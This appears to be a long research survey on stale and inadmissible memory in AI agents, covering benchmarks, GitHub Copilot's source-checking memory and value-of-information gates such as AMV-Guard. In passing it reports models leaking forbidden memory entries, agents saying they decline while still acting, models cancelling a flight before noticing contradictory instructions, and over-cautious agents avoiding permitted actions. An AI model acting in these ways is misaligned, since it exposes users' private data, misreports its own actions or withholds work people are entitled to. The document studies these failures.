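An append-only memory never retires an entry. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared such a memory with having none, in a simulation where an agent chooses a tool for each task and its memory records which tools have worked. The accepted tool later changes without notice. The append-only memory did well before this change, but after a full reversal it succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for no memory. A version that processed real data files gave nearly the same result, 20.3% against 29.8%. The gap was far larger in a simulation of changing user preferences, where the success rate was 13.8% with the append-only memory and 83.7% with none.

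In these three tests, a fixed program rather than a language model read the memory and acted on it. The figures therefore show what happens when an agent always follows its entries, but not how often a real agent would. Zhou and colleagues tested a language model on questions from the same family as those of Poikarayil and colleagues. It scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% with memory that kept only the latest value of each fact, but they report no score without memory. The StaleBench result, where accuracy fell from 8.8% to zero, is more direct evidence that a language model can do worse with outdated entries than with none, although the model in that test saw only the outdated version.

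Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition under which append-only memory is less accurate than no memory:

$$\xi\eta>b$$

Here ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that it follows that entry, and b is the accuracy gained from entries that are still current. If the agent retrieves outdated entries for half of the questions and follows them 60% of the time, they lower accuracy by 30 percentage points. The memory is then worse than none if b is less than 30 points.

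For private facts, b is usually large, because an agent without memory can't know when the user's flight returns. Even a poorly maintained memory will therefore usually give higher accuracy than no memory. This can change if wrong answers are penalized more than refusals. Suppose an agent with an old memory answers 60% of such questions correctly and 30% wrongly, and declines the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the agent scores 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 points per question. An agent without memory would decline every question and score 0, so this user would be better off without the memory, even though it produces twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

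How much outdated entries cost a system depends heavily on how often they come back. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), systems passed 75.8% of tests when the retrieved text was free of harmful outdated entries and 6.0% when it wasn't. If such entries come back in a share π of tests, the expected pass rate is

$$(1-\pi)\times 0.758+\pi\times 0.060$$

Mem0 returned harmful outdated entries in 27% of tests, and another system did so in 8%. From those rates, the formula gives expected pass rates of 57.0% and 70.2%. The observed gap between the two systems was 12 points, close to the predicted 13. Tests where systems return outdated entries may also be harder for other reasons, so a developer probably can't use the formula to work out exactly how much a cleaner store would raise the pass rate.

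### Declining when the right answer is "uncertain"

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether a memory system declines when it should. Of its 500 questions about long chat histories, 30 are based on something the user never said. In one example, the user has talked about a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank, and the question is how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank. The correct reply is that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank.

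With 30 such questions, each one moves the score on them by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between systems mean little. A system that never declined would lose at most 6 points of its overall score, so developers have little reason to care about declining. The questions also test only whether a fact was ever mentioned. The fish-tank question, for example, would have had the same answer a month earlier. The questions therefore don't test whether a system can recognize a stale entry, which once supported a right answer.

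*MEME* (2026), a benchmark with 100 simulated conversation histories, has a task called Absence that tests whether a system recognizes when a later event has made a stored fact uncertain. For example, a user gives their commute time, then moves to another city without mentioning their new commute. If asked before the move, the system should report the old time. If asked afterwards, it should reply that the commute time is uncertain. It gets credit only if both replies are right, so a system that never stored the commute time can't pass by declining to answer.

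Six memory systems averaged 2% on this task, and the best reached 6%. The average rose only to 3% when the user had stated a rule for working out the new value. GPT-4.1-mini scored 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34% when given the whole conversation instead of a memory store.

The scores partly depend on the prompt. Five of the six systems were instructed to give only the value, which discourages "uncertain" as a reply. A trial on 20 histories used a different prompt, with instructions to identify what the fact depended on and check whether that had changed. The score rose to 42% for a plain similarity search and 38% for Mem0. But when the same prompt was used for every question, the similarity search's accuracy on simple recall fell from 95% to 55%.

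Retrieving more passages helped only a little. When the prompt included the 20 or 40 closest passages, it contained both the dependency and the change in 84% of the remaining failures on Absence.

The best result came from a system that keeps its notes in one text file, which Claude Opus 4.7 managed. Opus recorded what each fact depended on and revised the dependent notes as soon as something changed. This system scored 60% on Absence, compared with 8% when GPT-4.1-mini managed the file, though the scores suggest that this comparison rests on only about 25 questions. Using Opus also cost about 23 times as much and lowered exact recall from 95% to 60%. The same answering model scored 80% when given only the relevant facts, well above its score with even the best memory system.

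### True entries that the agent should not use

An entry can be true and current and still be wrong for the question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, separate relevance, which is whether an entry can help answer a question, from admissibility, which is whether the agent may use it. They define admissibility with three checks:

- Does the entry belong to the right user or project?
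- Do the rules allow its use for this purpose?
- Does it describe the period the question is about?

Their examples show why an agent often can't tell from an entry's text alone whether to use it. A question about what Monica bought at a market brings back a remark about smoked trout and greens, but the remark belongs to Dr. Marcus Ellison. Another user tells the assistant to forget some details about a phone, then asks which ones it can still use, and the search returns the battery details it was told to forget. A third user asks for the Lisbon departure date for an out-of-office reply. One entry gives March 7, but a later one confirms that the original March 14 flight is going ahead after all.

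Users sometimes need outdated entries. To explain how the timing of someone's diabetes medicine has changed, the agent needs every earlier schedule as well as the current one. The stale June 7 entry correctly answers "When was I originally going to fly back?", even though it is wrong for "When do I fly back?". When the agent checks an entry's period, it therefore has to consider the question as well as the entry.

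The ownership check is the easiest of the three to automate if the store labels each entry with its user. Wang and colleagues compared an unrestricted search with one restricted to the right user's entries, using 3,767 questions from two benchmarks. The restriction removed all other users' entries from the results and raised the share of needed entries among the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3%, because those entries no longer took up places. Three readers then answered 5 to 7 percentage points more questions correctly, though the better search may explain that gain. The labels have to be accurate, because the restricted search lost its clear advantage when they were missing or swapped for 20% of entries.

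Even strong models did badly when they judged entries by their text alone, without labels. On entries from 72 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.626 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.522, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers required a threshold that wrongly rejected at most 1% of the needed entries, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations and Gemini had no threshold that qualified. The text of a remark about smoked trout doesn't show who made it, so the agent has to record the owner when it writes the entry.

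Some models ignore a forbidden memory entry when it appears in the prompt, but others sometimes reveal it. In 16 constructed scenarios, Wang and colleagues put a relevant but forbidden entry in the prompt and checked whether its content appeared in the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash never revealed it. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed it 15.6 percentage points more often than when the entry was withheld, and Claude Opus 5 did so 12.5 points more often, though with so few scenarios the Opus difference could be due to chance.

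Permitted use is much harder to judge than ownership or period. Wang and colleagues had two trained annotators label 207 pairs of questions and entries, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.981 for ownership, 0.670 for period and 0.083 for whether the rules prohibited use. The last figure is unstable because prohibited entries were rare in the sample, but it gives little reason to expect a model to infer permission from context. A user or developer should state what an entry may be used for, for example by marking a medical note as usable for booking appointments but not for drafting emails to an employer.

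If the agent may not use an entry, its reply should be the same as if the search had not returned it. A refusal such as "I found a June 7 flight, but it belongs to your colleague" still reveals the colleague's flight date.

Each check can end in "yes", "no" or "unresolved". In the scheme from Wang and colleagues, one "no" excludes the entry, and the agent may use it only if all three results are "yes". Any other combination leaves the entry unresolved, for instance when its owner is known but its date is missing. The agent then has to find out more from the entry's source or the user before relying on it.

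## Checking a memory against its source before using it

If the memory store recorded where an entry came from, an agent can settle some doubts about the entry by opening its source. This is easiest for coding agents, because the source is usually a file in the project they are working on.

### How GitHub Copilot checks its entries

In January 2026, GitHub described the memory of its coding assistant, Copilot, in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Each entry contains a fact, a reason for remembering it, and citations, which are file names with line numbers.

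In GitHub's example, Copilot reviews a pull request (a set of proposed code changes) from an experienced developer. The developer updates the version number of an API, the interface that other programs use to access the software, in three files. Copilot stores the fact that the number must match in all three and notes that a mismatch can cause subtle bugs. It cites line 12 of a client file, line 8 of a server file and line 37 of the documentation, all of which contain "v2.1.4".

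When an agent later starts work on the project, the software puts the most recent entries in its prompt, with an instruction to open the cited lines before relying on an entry. What the agent should do next depends on what it finds:

- If the lines support the entry and the entry is useful, the agent uses it and stores it again, which renews its date.
- If the code contradicts the entry, or the cited lines don't exist, the agent stores a corrected version.

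An agent that changes the version number in one file therefore knows to change the other two.

GitHub's agents check a stored entry against the code when they read it. The check takes a few file reads, and GitHub found no significant delay. It compares the entry with the branch the agent is working on, because a project usually has several branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and a convention from one branch may never reach the others. GitHub also considered a separate service to clean up the store in the background, but expected it to be complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to reconcile entries with the code when reading them.

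The check depends on the agent following its prompt, since GitHub describes no software that blocks an unchecked entry. Also, according to the entry, three version numbers must match, but the cited lines show only that they do match. Copilot inferred the rule from watching one developer change them together. If the numbers later differ, the agent can't tell from those lines whether the rule no longer applies or somebody broke it.

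In January, GitHub announced that entries expire automatically after 28 days. According to its documentation as of June, Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses one. The later wording may only describe the same behaviour more clearly, since agents could already renew an entry by storing it again.

Copilot's memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March. In *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), GitHub promises that stale or inaccurate context is "never used", but checking a memory against its source can't guarantee that.

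### What GitHub tested

GitHub planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents caught and corrected them in every test case, but GitHub doesn't report how many cases there were. The entries were also easy to catch, because the cited lines clearly didn't support them. A harder test would cite a line that seems to support the false fact, such as a misleading comment.

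In a second test, agents filled the memory store by working through old tasks, with extra entries from abandoned branches added to make it less reliable. Using this store raised the precision of Copilot's code reviews by 3% and their recall by 4%.

GitHub then compared real use with and without memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77%. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they measure the effect of the memory as a whole. To isolate the effect of the check, GitHub would have needed a third group that used the same entries without checking them. The 7-point gain in merged pull requests could have come entirely from entries that were already correct.

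*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five other memory systems with the coding agent Claude Code. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed without memory, the best system raised its success rate from 35.3% to 42.6%. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, the rate was 94.0% without memory and averaged 93.3% with memory of a long project history, a difference too small to mean much.

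The researchers found 115 failed attempts in which a memory had visibly shaped the decision that failed, all on tasks the agent had always solved without memory. The most common mistake was applying an old solution to the wrong part of the code, and agents repeatedly did this even after finding the right files. Checking such a memory against its source wouldn't help much, because the record of the old solution can be accurate.

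### Short summaries backed by the full log

When a note comes from a conversation instead of code, the agent can keep the conversation to check the note against. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiered memory called TierMem. The upper tier holds short summaries, and the lower tier holds the full log, divided into pages of about 1,000 tokens that never change. Each summary links to the pages it came from. If a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences" and the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the log still contains the allergy.

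TierMem searches the summaries first, and a small model called the router checks whether they are sufficient. If they are, the system answers from them. Otherwise, it opens the linked pages and, if those don't help, searches the rest of the log for a limited number of rounds. In one case, a question asks which books Joanna recommended to Nate. The summaries include a fantasy series but not its title, so the system opens the log.

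To train the router, Zhu and colleagues had the system answer each question twice, once from the summaries and once from the log. They labelled a question as needing the log if only the log produced a good answer. The table shows the results on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, another benchmark of questions about long conversations.

| Benchmark | What the system reads | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
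|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 |
| LoCoMo | Summaries, then the log if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| LoCoMo | Always the log | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 |
| LongMemEval | Summaries only | 67.8% | 380 | 5.4 |
| LongMemEval | Summaries, then the log if needed | 75.2% | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| LongMemEval | Always the log | 80.8% | 7,298 | 13.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54.1% fewer input tokens on LoCoMo than always reading the log, and took 60.7% less time. The token figure excludes the router's input, but the table includes it, which reduces the saving to 46%. TierMem recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that the summaries had lost on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval, it recovered little more than half and saved only a third of the tokens.

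The links made answers traceable and also improved accuracy. On LoCoMo, when the system opened the log, it answered 81.7% of questions correctly with the links and 77.5% when it had to search the whole log without them.

TierMem can also supplement the summaries with details it finds in the log. After two rounds of additions, the same questions took 2,419 tokens each instead of 3,958, with almost no loss of accuracy. Users who rarely repeat a question would save less.

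The router is the weak point. It opened the log for 39.0% of the LoCoMo questions, including only 71.7% of those that needed it. Zhu and colleagues found that it often accepted summaries that shared keywords with the question but lacked the exact detail needed to answer it.

TierMem also did not help on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts. It scored 74.4%, compared with 75.6% for summaries alone and 84.6% for always reading the log, probably because outdated summaries pass the router's sufficiency test.

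### When a newer record has replaced the source

A working link can lead to an outdated source. Suppose the travel assistant's entry links to the airline's first confirmation email. That email gives June 7 as the return date, so opening it confirms the wrong answer. The agent needs the later email about June 9, and it will find that email reliably only if the store records that it replaced the first.

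*PACMI* (2026) proposes a store that keeps such records and tracks the conclusions based on them. When new evidence replaces an entry, the system marks the old entry as superseded and flags conclusions based on it for verification. It keeps the original text, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

Even then, the agent has to open the link. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, August 2026) tests whether agents do so when they can't check everything. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business and may check the sources of only two. According to one memory, a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. A newer record has withdrawn this ban, but nobody has updated the memory. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting. The memory's source shows the original record with the newer one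 beneath it, so one check is enough to discover the change.

Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose to check that memory in 20.1% of 900 episodes. If they had picked two of the six memories at random, they would have checked it about a third of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with neutral wording, the models checked the same memory in 66.9% of episodes.

The next table covers the 300 episodes in which the newer record had withdrawn the ban and the models either chose both checks themselves or had one assigned.

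| How the two checks were chosen | Decisions that followed the newer record |
|---|---|
| The model chose both | 34 of 150 |
| One was assigned to the outdated memory | 145 of 150 |

When the models chose for themselves whether to check, they opened the outdated memory's source in 32 episodes and followed the newer record every time. In the other 118 episodes, they followed the newer record only twice. Ten other models showed the same pattern. They followed the newer record in 92 of 250 decisions when they chose freely and in 247 of 250 when the check was assigned.

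Assigning a check requires knowing which memory is outdated, and a real agent doesn't know that. But allowing the models four checks instead of two raised the share of episodes in which they chose to check the outdated memory from 17.0% to 88.7%. Nakayashiki also tried a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on a possible action. In a store with three such memories, the instruction raised the number of decisions that followed the newer record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no clear benefit.

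These results probably overstate how well source checks would work in practice. Opening a link in the tests always revealed the newer record, but a real link may show only the old one. The one-sentence instruction was also tested under favourable conditions, because the outdated ban applied to the most tempting action.

In every mistake, the agent avoided an action that was allowed again, much as an over-cautious agent declines a question it could answer. The experiment doesn't cover the more dangerous case in which a memory permits something that a newer record forbids.

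### When the cited lines no longer show what matters

A change elsewhere in a project can make a memory entry false even when the lines it cites stay the same. In *EA-Graph*, Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) study agents that maintain a copy of a piece of software and check it against a reference version. Suppose an agent confirms that a function for VIP prices matches the reference, and notes where it looked. The function reads the VIP rate from a table in another file. A new reference version then arrives with a different rate. The note is now false, although the function's own lines are unchanged and the program still builds.

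The proposed remedy is to store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from content, for everything the original check relied on, including the single table entry. Software recomputes the hashes before anyone reuses the result. If one has changed, the agent can no longer rely on the earlier result and has to look at the new content. If that content isn't available, the software marks the result "unprovable", so the agent doesn't have to guess the new rate or delete code that may still be right.

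Hashing whole files would be simpler but would produce many false alarms. In the researchers' test projects, it would have flagged about 88 of 96 functions as possibly outdated when the update had affected only about 17.

Hsu and colleagues tested two models on seven generated projects. After an update, each model had to identify which earlier results it could no longer rely on. The table gives the median score, where 1 is perfect.

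| What the model had from the earlier session | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Results with hashes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Written notes of what was checked and where | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| Nothing | 0.286 | 1.000 |

Haiku did not do detectably better with notes about where to look than with no notes. Sonnet could usually work out what had changed by comparing the new reference with the copy it kept. This comparison was unusually easy because the whole reference fitted into one session. Copilot's citations also record locations without hashes, but each entry states a fact that the agent can compare with the cited lines.

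An entry can still be true after its source's hash changes. In the API example, every new release changes all three cited lines, but the rule that they must match remains true. The agent should therefore treat a changed hash as a reason to read the source again. A missing hash is worse because it gives no warning. If the agent never recorded that its result depended on the VIP rate, the result will pass every later check, even if the rate changes.

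The agent also has to open the current version of the source, not an old copy in a search index. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, gave two small models outdated snippets showing how to call a function. One model wrote obsolete calls in 15 of 17 cases and the other in 13. With no snippet, they wrote no obsolete calls but got only 1 of 17 right. Adding the current snippet beside the old one prevented most of the obsolete calls.

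### When the source is wrong

Code comments are a common source of false entries, because a program runs the same way whether or not its comments are true. Dolezal (2026), in *Semantic memory for coding agents needs a history*, gives an example from Dosu, a company that sells knowledge tools for coding agents. On October 26, 2025, its developers added a comment about what to do until they moved some code from Celery to DBOS, two systems for running background tasks. They moved the code off Celery a week later and removed their Celery application on November 15. The comment was still there when Dolezal checked for an article published in October 2026.

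If an agent stores "this code runs on Celery" and cites a comment that is now outdated, it will confirm a false memory when it checks the comment. The agent would do better to cite the code that starts the task, because developers have to change that code when they switch systems.

Someone could also write a misleading comment on purpose. Copilot reduces this risk by recording facts about a project only in response to actions by people who have permission to change it, but those people can still make mistakes or act in bad faith.

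### When the only source is something the user said

In May 2026, Copilot began to store personal preferences as well as facts about projects. GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) gives examples such as commit style (how the user describes code changes), the structure of pull requests and tone. A stored preference may cite the user's own words, but no file can show that it is wrong. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" to confirm that a preference still applies.

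A quotation proves that the user once asked for short commit messages, but not that they still want them. Expiry may not help either, because if Copilot applies the preference every week and counts each use as a validation, the 28-day timer could keep restarting without new evidence. Copilot's code reviews avoid this problem by using only facts about the project.

The source of a memory is often not the best authority on whether it is still true. The best authority on a preference is the user, whom the agent can ask. For a return flight, it is the airline's booking system. The conversation log would show only that the summarising model copied the flight's date, "June 7", correctly. Sometimes the agent can't reach any authority, for instance when the user has mentioned a friend's food allergy and the friend isn't there to ask. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) treats some memories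 as having no available check and lets the agent decline in such cases.

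## Deciding whether to act on a memory, check it first or decline

Suppose an assistant has stored a user's address. The user supplied it sixty days ago, no other entry contradicts it, and its recorded confidence is 0.72. If the assistant is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address would be more trouble than the occasional mistake, so it should send them without checking. If it is about to send something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline if it can't. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (October 2026) uses this example to argue that an entry's age, source and confidence aren't enough to decide whether it needs checking, because they are the same in both cases. The decision also depends on the action and on how much harm an error would do.

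Models don't seem to become more cautious by themselves when a task would change something. *AgentAbstain* tested 17 models on tasks they should have declined. Their replies amounted to refusals 63.0% of the time when the task would have changed something, such as by sending an email, and 62.0% of the time when it only called for a report. In 115 runs (2.6%), the agent told the user it was declining but also gave an answer or took an action it should have withheld. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

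### Which entries an action depends on

A search made before sending the parcel might return the user's address, their preferred courier and a note about a holiday in the same city. The paper distinguishes three increasingly narrow groups of entries:

- Relevant entries are related to the task. All three qualify.
- Action-supporting entries are those the action relies on to be correct. The address and the courier qualify.
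- Critical entries are those where an error would materially change the cost of the action. The address is critical for the valuable parcel, but perhaps not for the routine documents.

Only critical entries are worth checking. AMV-Guard, the system described in the paper, tries to find them for each action. It runs after the agent plans an action and before a tool carries it out, and it examines only actions that change something. In one test, it had the same four entries about a simulated phone each time, two doubtful and two safe, and only the proposed action changed. Sending a message depended on the contact's number and the mobile connection, while changing the Wi-Fi setting depended on the other two entries. Across 500 cases, AMV-Guard always checked an entry when the action relied on the doubtful pair and never when it relied on the safe pair.

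### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an entry has a 20% chance of being false. Declining means a loss of 1, because the parcel doesn't go out, and acting on a false entry means a loss of θ. Acting without a check therefore means an average loss of 0.2θ. If the agent can't check the entry, it should act when θ is below 5 and decline when θ is above 5, which is the threshold rule for answers applied to an action.

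Suppose the agent can run a check that lowers its payoff by 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, whether the entry is true or false. Out of 100 such entries, 80 are true and 20 are false.

| Result of the check | True entries | False entries | Chance that the entry is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the entry | 72 | 2 | 2 of 74, or 2.7% |
| Contradicts the entry | 8 | 18 | 18 of 26, or 69% |

An agent that acts after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction has an expected loss of 0.36 + 0.02θ. The check contributes 0.1, declining 26% of the time contributes 0.26, and acting on a false entry 2% of the time contributes 0.02θ.

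Acting straight away has a lower average loss than checking first when 0.2θ is less than 0.36 + 0.02θ, which is when θ is below 2. Declining straight away has a lower average loss than checking first when 0.36 + 0.02θ is more than 1, which is when θ is above 32. Between 2 and 32, the agent should check first. The next table gives the average loss for each choice at three values of θ.

| Cost of an error (θ) | Act now | Check first | Decline now | Best choice |
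|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Act |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | Check |
| 40 | 8.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Decline |

In the top and bottom rows, checking adds 0.1 to the agent's expected loss without changing what it does, bringing the totals to 0.30 and 1.10. When the loss from an error is 1, the agent should act even after a contradiction, since a 69% chance of losing 1 is better than losing 1 for certain by declining. When the loss from an error is 40, it should decline even after a confirmation, since a 2.7% chance of losing 40 is an average loss of 1.08, slightly more than the loss of 1 from declining.

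Decision theorists call the benefit of a check its value of information, an idea that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. It is the cost of the best decision now, minus the average cost of the best decision after seeing the result. In the example, that is

$$\min(0.2\,\theta,\,1)-\big[0.74\min(0.027\,\theta,\,1)+0.26\min(0.69\,\theta,\,1)\big]$$

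Checking the memory first is worthwhile when it reduces the loss by more than the 0.1 that the check itself adds. The reduction is greatest when θ is 5, where acting and declining lead to the same loss. At that point it is 0.64, or 0.54 after subtracting the 0.1.

A check can lower the average risk only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose the planned action has a 20% risk, and a check has a 74% chance of lowering that to 2.7% and a 26% chance of raising it to 69%. If the agent will act whatever the result, the average risk is still 20%. An agent that scored checks by how much they reduce the risk of the planned action would therefore never make one.

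The upper limit of 32 comes from the check's errors. If the check were 99% reliable, the limit would rise to about 347. A perfect check would remove the limit, as long as it cost less than 0.8. So for a very valuable parcel, a better check may help more than a better memory.

An agent can also check a memory by showing the user a preview of the action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that acting yields information when the user can correct the result. For example, showing the user a filled-in shipping label could reveal a wrong address before the package ships.

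### Whether models choose useful checks

A fact can be important and still not be worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company planning a blend of sweets without knowing today's ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it can't improve the plan. Asking about maltose could, because its true price changes the best blend.

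One benchmark has 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knows facts missing from the records. Some of those facts change the best plan. Others seem just as important but don't affect it, such as a required return time for a second delivery van that would be back by then anyway. Four leading models uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of those that only seemed to. Depending on the model, 58 to 98% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5 to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

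Models do better when given the probabilities. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) describes a game in which a prize is in one of three boxes, and opening a box to look reduces the prize's value. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games without the probabilities and in 94% with them. The comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody could work out the best strategy without those numbers. In a more realistic test, the model could answer a question directly or accept a penalty to search first. Giving it a corrected estimate of its chance of being right raised its average score only from 0.283 to 0.293.

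Checking also takes time away from the task. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents a limited number of steps, and each check used one. On simulated tool tasks, removing the model's reported uncertainty from the rule for choosing checks raised the accuracy of the model's beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%, but lowered the share of tasks it completed from 20.5% to 8.2%.

### How AMV-Guard works

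When the agent proposes an action, AMV-Guard goes through these steps:

1. It lists the action's premises, meaning what must be true for the action to work and be allowed. A language model proposes some, and fixed rules based on the tool's description add others.
2. It estimates the chance that each supporting entry is wrong, using features such as the entry's age, its source, and how many other entries support or contradict it. A formula fitted to past cases turns these into a probability.
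3. It works out the value of each available check, taking into account the check's cost and reliability and the cost of an error.
4. It makes the most valuable check, updates its probabilities and repeats the calculation.
5. It stops when no check is worth its cost, and then approves the action or declines.

If a check makes it nearly certain that a premise is false, AMV-Guard sends the evidence back to the agent, which can propose a different action. AMV-Guard declines without further checks if an essential premise can't be checked, or if the available checks conflict and nothing can settle which is right.

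Evaluating checks one at a time can make the agent decline too often. Suppose a message needs both the right phone number and a working connection, each premise has a 20% chance of being false, and an error carries a penalty of 10. Confirming only one premise still leaves a 20% risk from the other, so the agent should decline whatever that check finds. Neither check has value alone, but together they could make the message safe to send. AMV-Guard considers pairs of checks when no single check is worthwhile. On the development data, this raised the share of safe actions it approved from 17.0% to 100%. It approved no harmful actions with either method.

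AMV-Guard is also stricter than the worked example. In the main test, it approved an action only if the expected cost was at most 0.5 and the chance of an error costing more than 0.5 was at most 5%. With those limits, it would check the entry in the example if an error cost between 0.5 and 18.5, and decline if an error cost more. A developer who sets such limits is treating some risks as unacceptable even when their expected cost is low.

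### Results on a simulated phone

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and settings. An agent learned some facts in one session, then proposed an action from memory. In some cases, the researchers secretly changed the phone in between. They ran each of the 640 test cases three times, with different random results from the checks.

In 40 cases, the agent had misunderstood the request or chosen the wrong action from the start, so the researchers excluded those cases when scoring the gate. Of the other 600 proposed actions, 400 were harmful and 200 were safe. The fixed policy in the table had the same information as AMV-Guard, but its choice of checks didn't change in response to results. Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent carried out an approved action, including one proposed after feedback.

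| Method | Harmful actions approved, as a share of the 600 cases | Average checking cost | Coverage | Tasks completed | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Fixed policy | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard approved none of the harmful actions, and its checks cost 33.9% less than the fixed policy's. Checking everything cost more and still let many harmful actions through, because that method didn't account for the remaining risk before acting.

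Two-thirds of the original actions were harmful, so a coverage of 44.17% is less cautious than it looks. AMV-Guard approved all 200 safe actions, which make up 33.3% of the cases, and the rest of its coverage came from new actions that the agent proposed after feedback. In another 31.83% of cases, the agent finished after feedback without needing an approved action, and in 24.00% the gate declined. The artificial mix of cases matters more for the probabilities, because AMV-Guard learned them from cases in which the researchers had often made the memory wrong. They would probably be too high for an ordinary store where most entries are right.

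Raw harm counts every harmful action in all 640 cases, whatever the reason. The 7.03% corresponds to 45 cases, most of which could come from the 40 in which the agent's plan was wrong from the start. For example, an assistant asked to send documents to the user's lawyer might send them to the user's accountant instead, which is harmful even if the accountant's address is correct. The gate's own score also covers only the first proposed action, so harm from an action proposed after feedback would count only toward raw harm.

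"Harm" isn't always as serious as it sounds, either. When the agent always acted, it completed 68.23% of tasks and caused harm in 68.75% of cases, so at least 37% of cases must have counted as both completed and harmful.

Another experiment varied only the penalty assigned to an error, keeping the action and the memory the same. AMV-Guard checked 0% of cases when the penalty was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. It approved no harmful actions at the high penalty, but at the medium penalty 64.2% of cases ended in a harmful action, the same as for a version that ignored the penalty. The headline result of zero harmful approvals therefore depends on where the developer sets the penalty.

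The savings also varied with the model that proposed the actions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, AMV-Guard cut checking costs by 58.9% compared with the fixed policy, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.79% to 70.16% and raw harm rose from 14.27% to 15.78%.

### Results in a less familiar setting

The researchers also tested AMV-Guard on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, running each of 100 tasks once with correct memories and once with stale ones. They treated everything an action needed as one premise with one combined check, so the experiment tested the decision rule but not the selection of premises.

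The results were weaker. AMV-Guard approved 70.53% of the safe actions and 15.79% of the harmful ones. The cost of checking was 21.3% lower than under the fixed policy, but the agent completed 28.0% of tasks, compared with 30.5% under the fixed policy and 35.5% with no gate. With AMV-Guard, 10.0% of runs were harmful, compared with 19.5% with no gate. AMV-Guard therefore led to 7.5 fewer completed tasks and 9.5 fewer harmful runs per 100 than no gate. Ignoring the cost of checking, that is worthwhile only if preventing a harmful run is worth more than about 0.8 completed tasks. The margins of error are wide, so the true figure could be quite different.

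AMV-Guard can't protect against a premise it never lists. In a separate test with familiar tools, it found every critical premise and approved no harmful actions. With tools from an unfamiliar domain, it missed 7.55% of the critical premises and, as a result, approved harmful actions in 15.19% of cases.

Accurate probabilities matter just as much. When the gate used raw confidence scores, it approved nearly every action and made no checks. As a result, 65.83% of cases ended in a harmful approval. Correcting the scores with the full training data reduced that rate to zero.

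AMV-Guard also requires the reliability of each check, which the simulation supplied. In the worked example, suppose an error carries a loss of 20 and the check confirms the entry. The agent calculates an expected loss of 0.54 from acting, so it acts. If the check were actually only 70% reliable, the average loss from acting would be 1.94, and the agent should have declined. Nobody has measured the reliability of most real checks, such as asking a busy user to confirm an address.

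### Using fixed rules instead

A developer who can't estimate these probabilities can set conditions the agent must meet before each action. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) place a checkpoint with three rules in front of the agent's tools. If a required detail is missing, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm the current state of something, it makes a limited check and hands the matter to a person if doubt remains. If the action has serious consequences, the agent needs the user's explicit approval.

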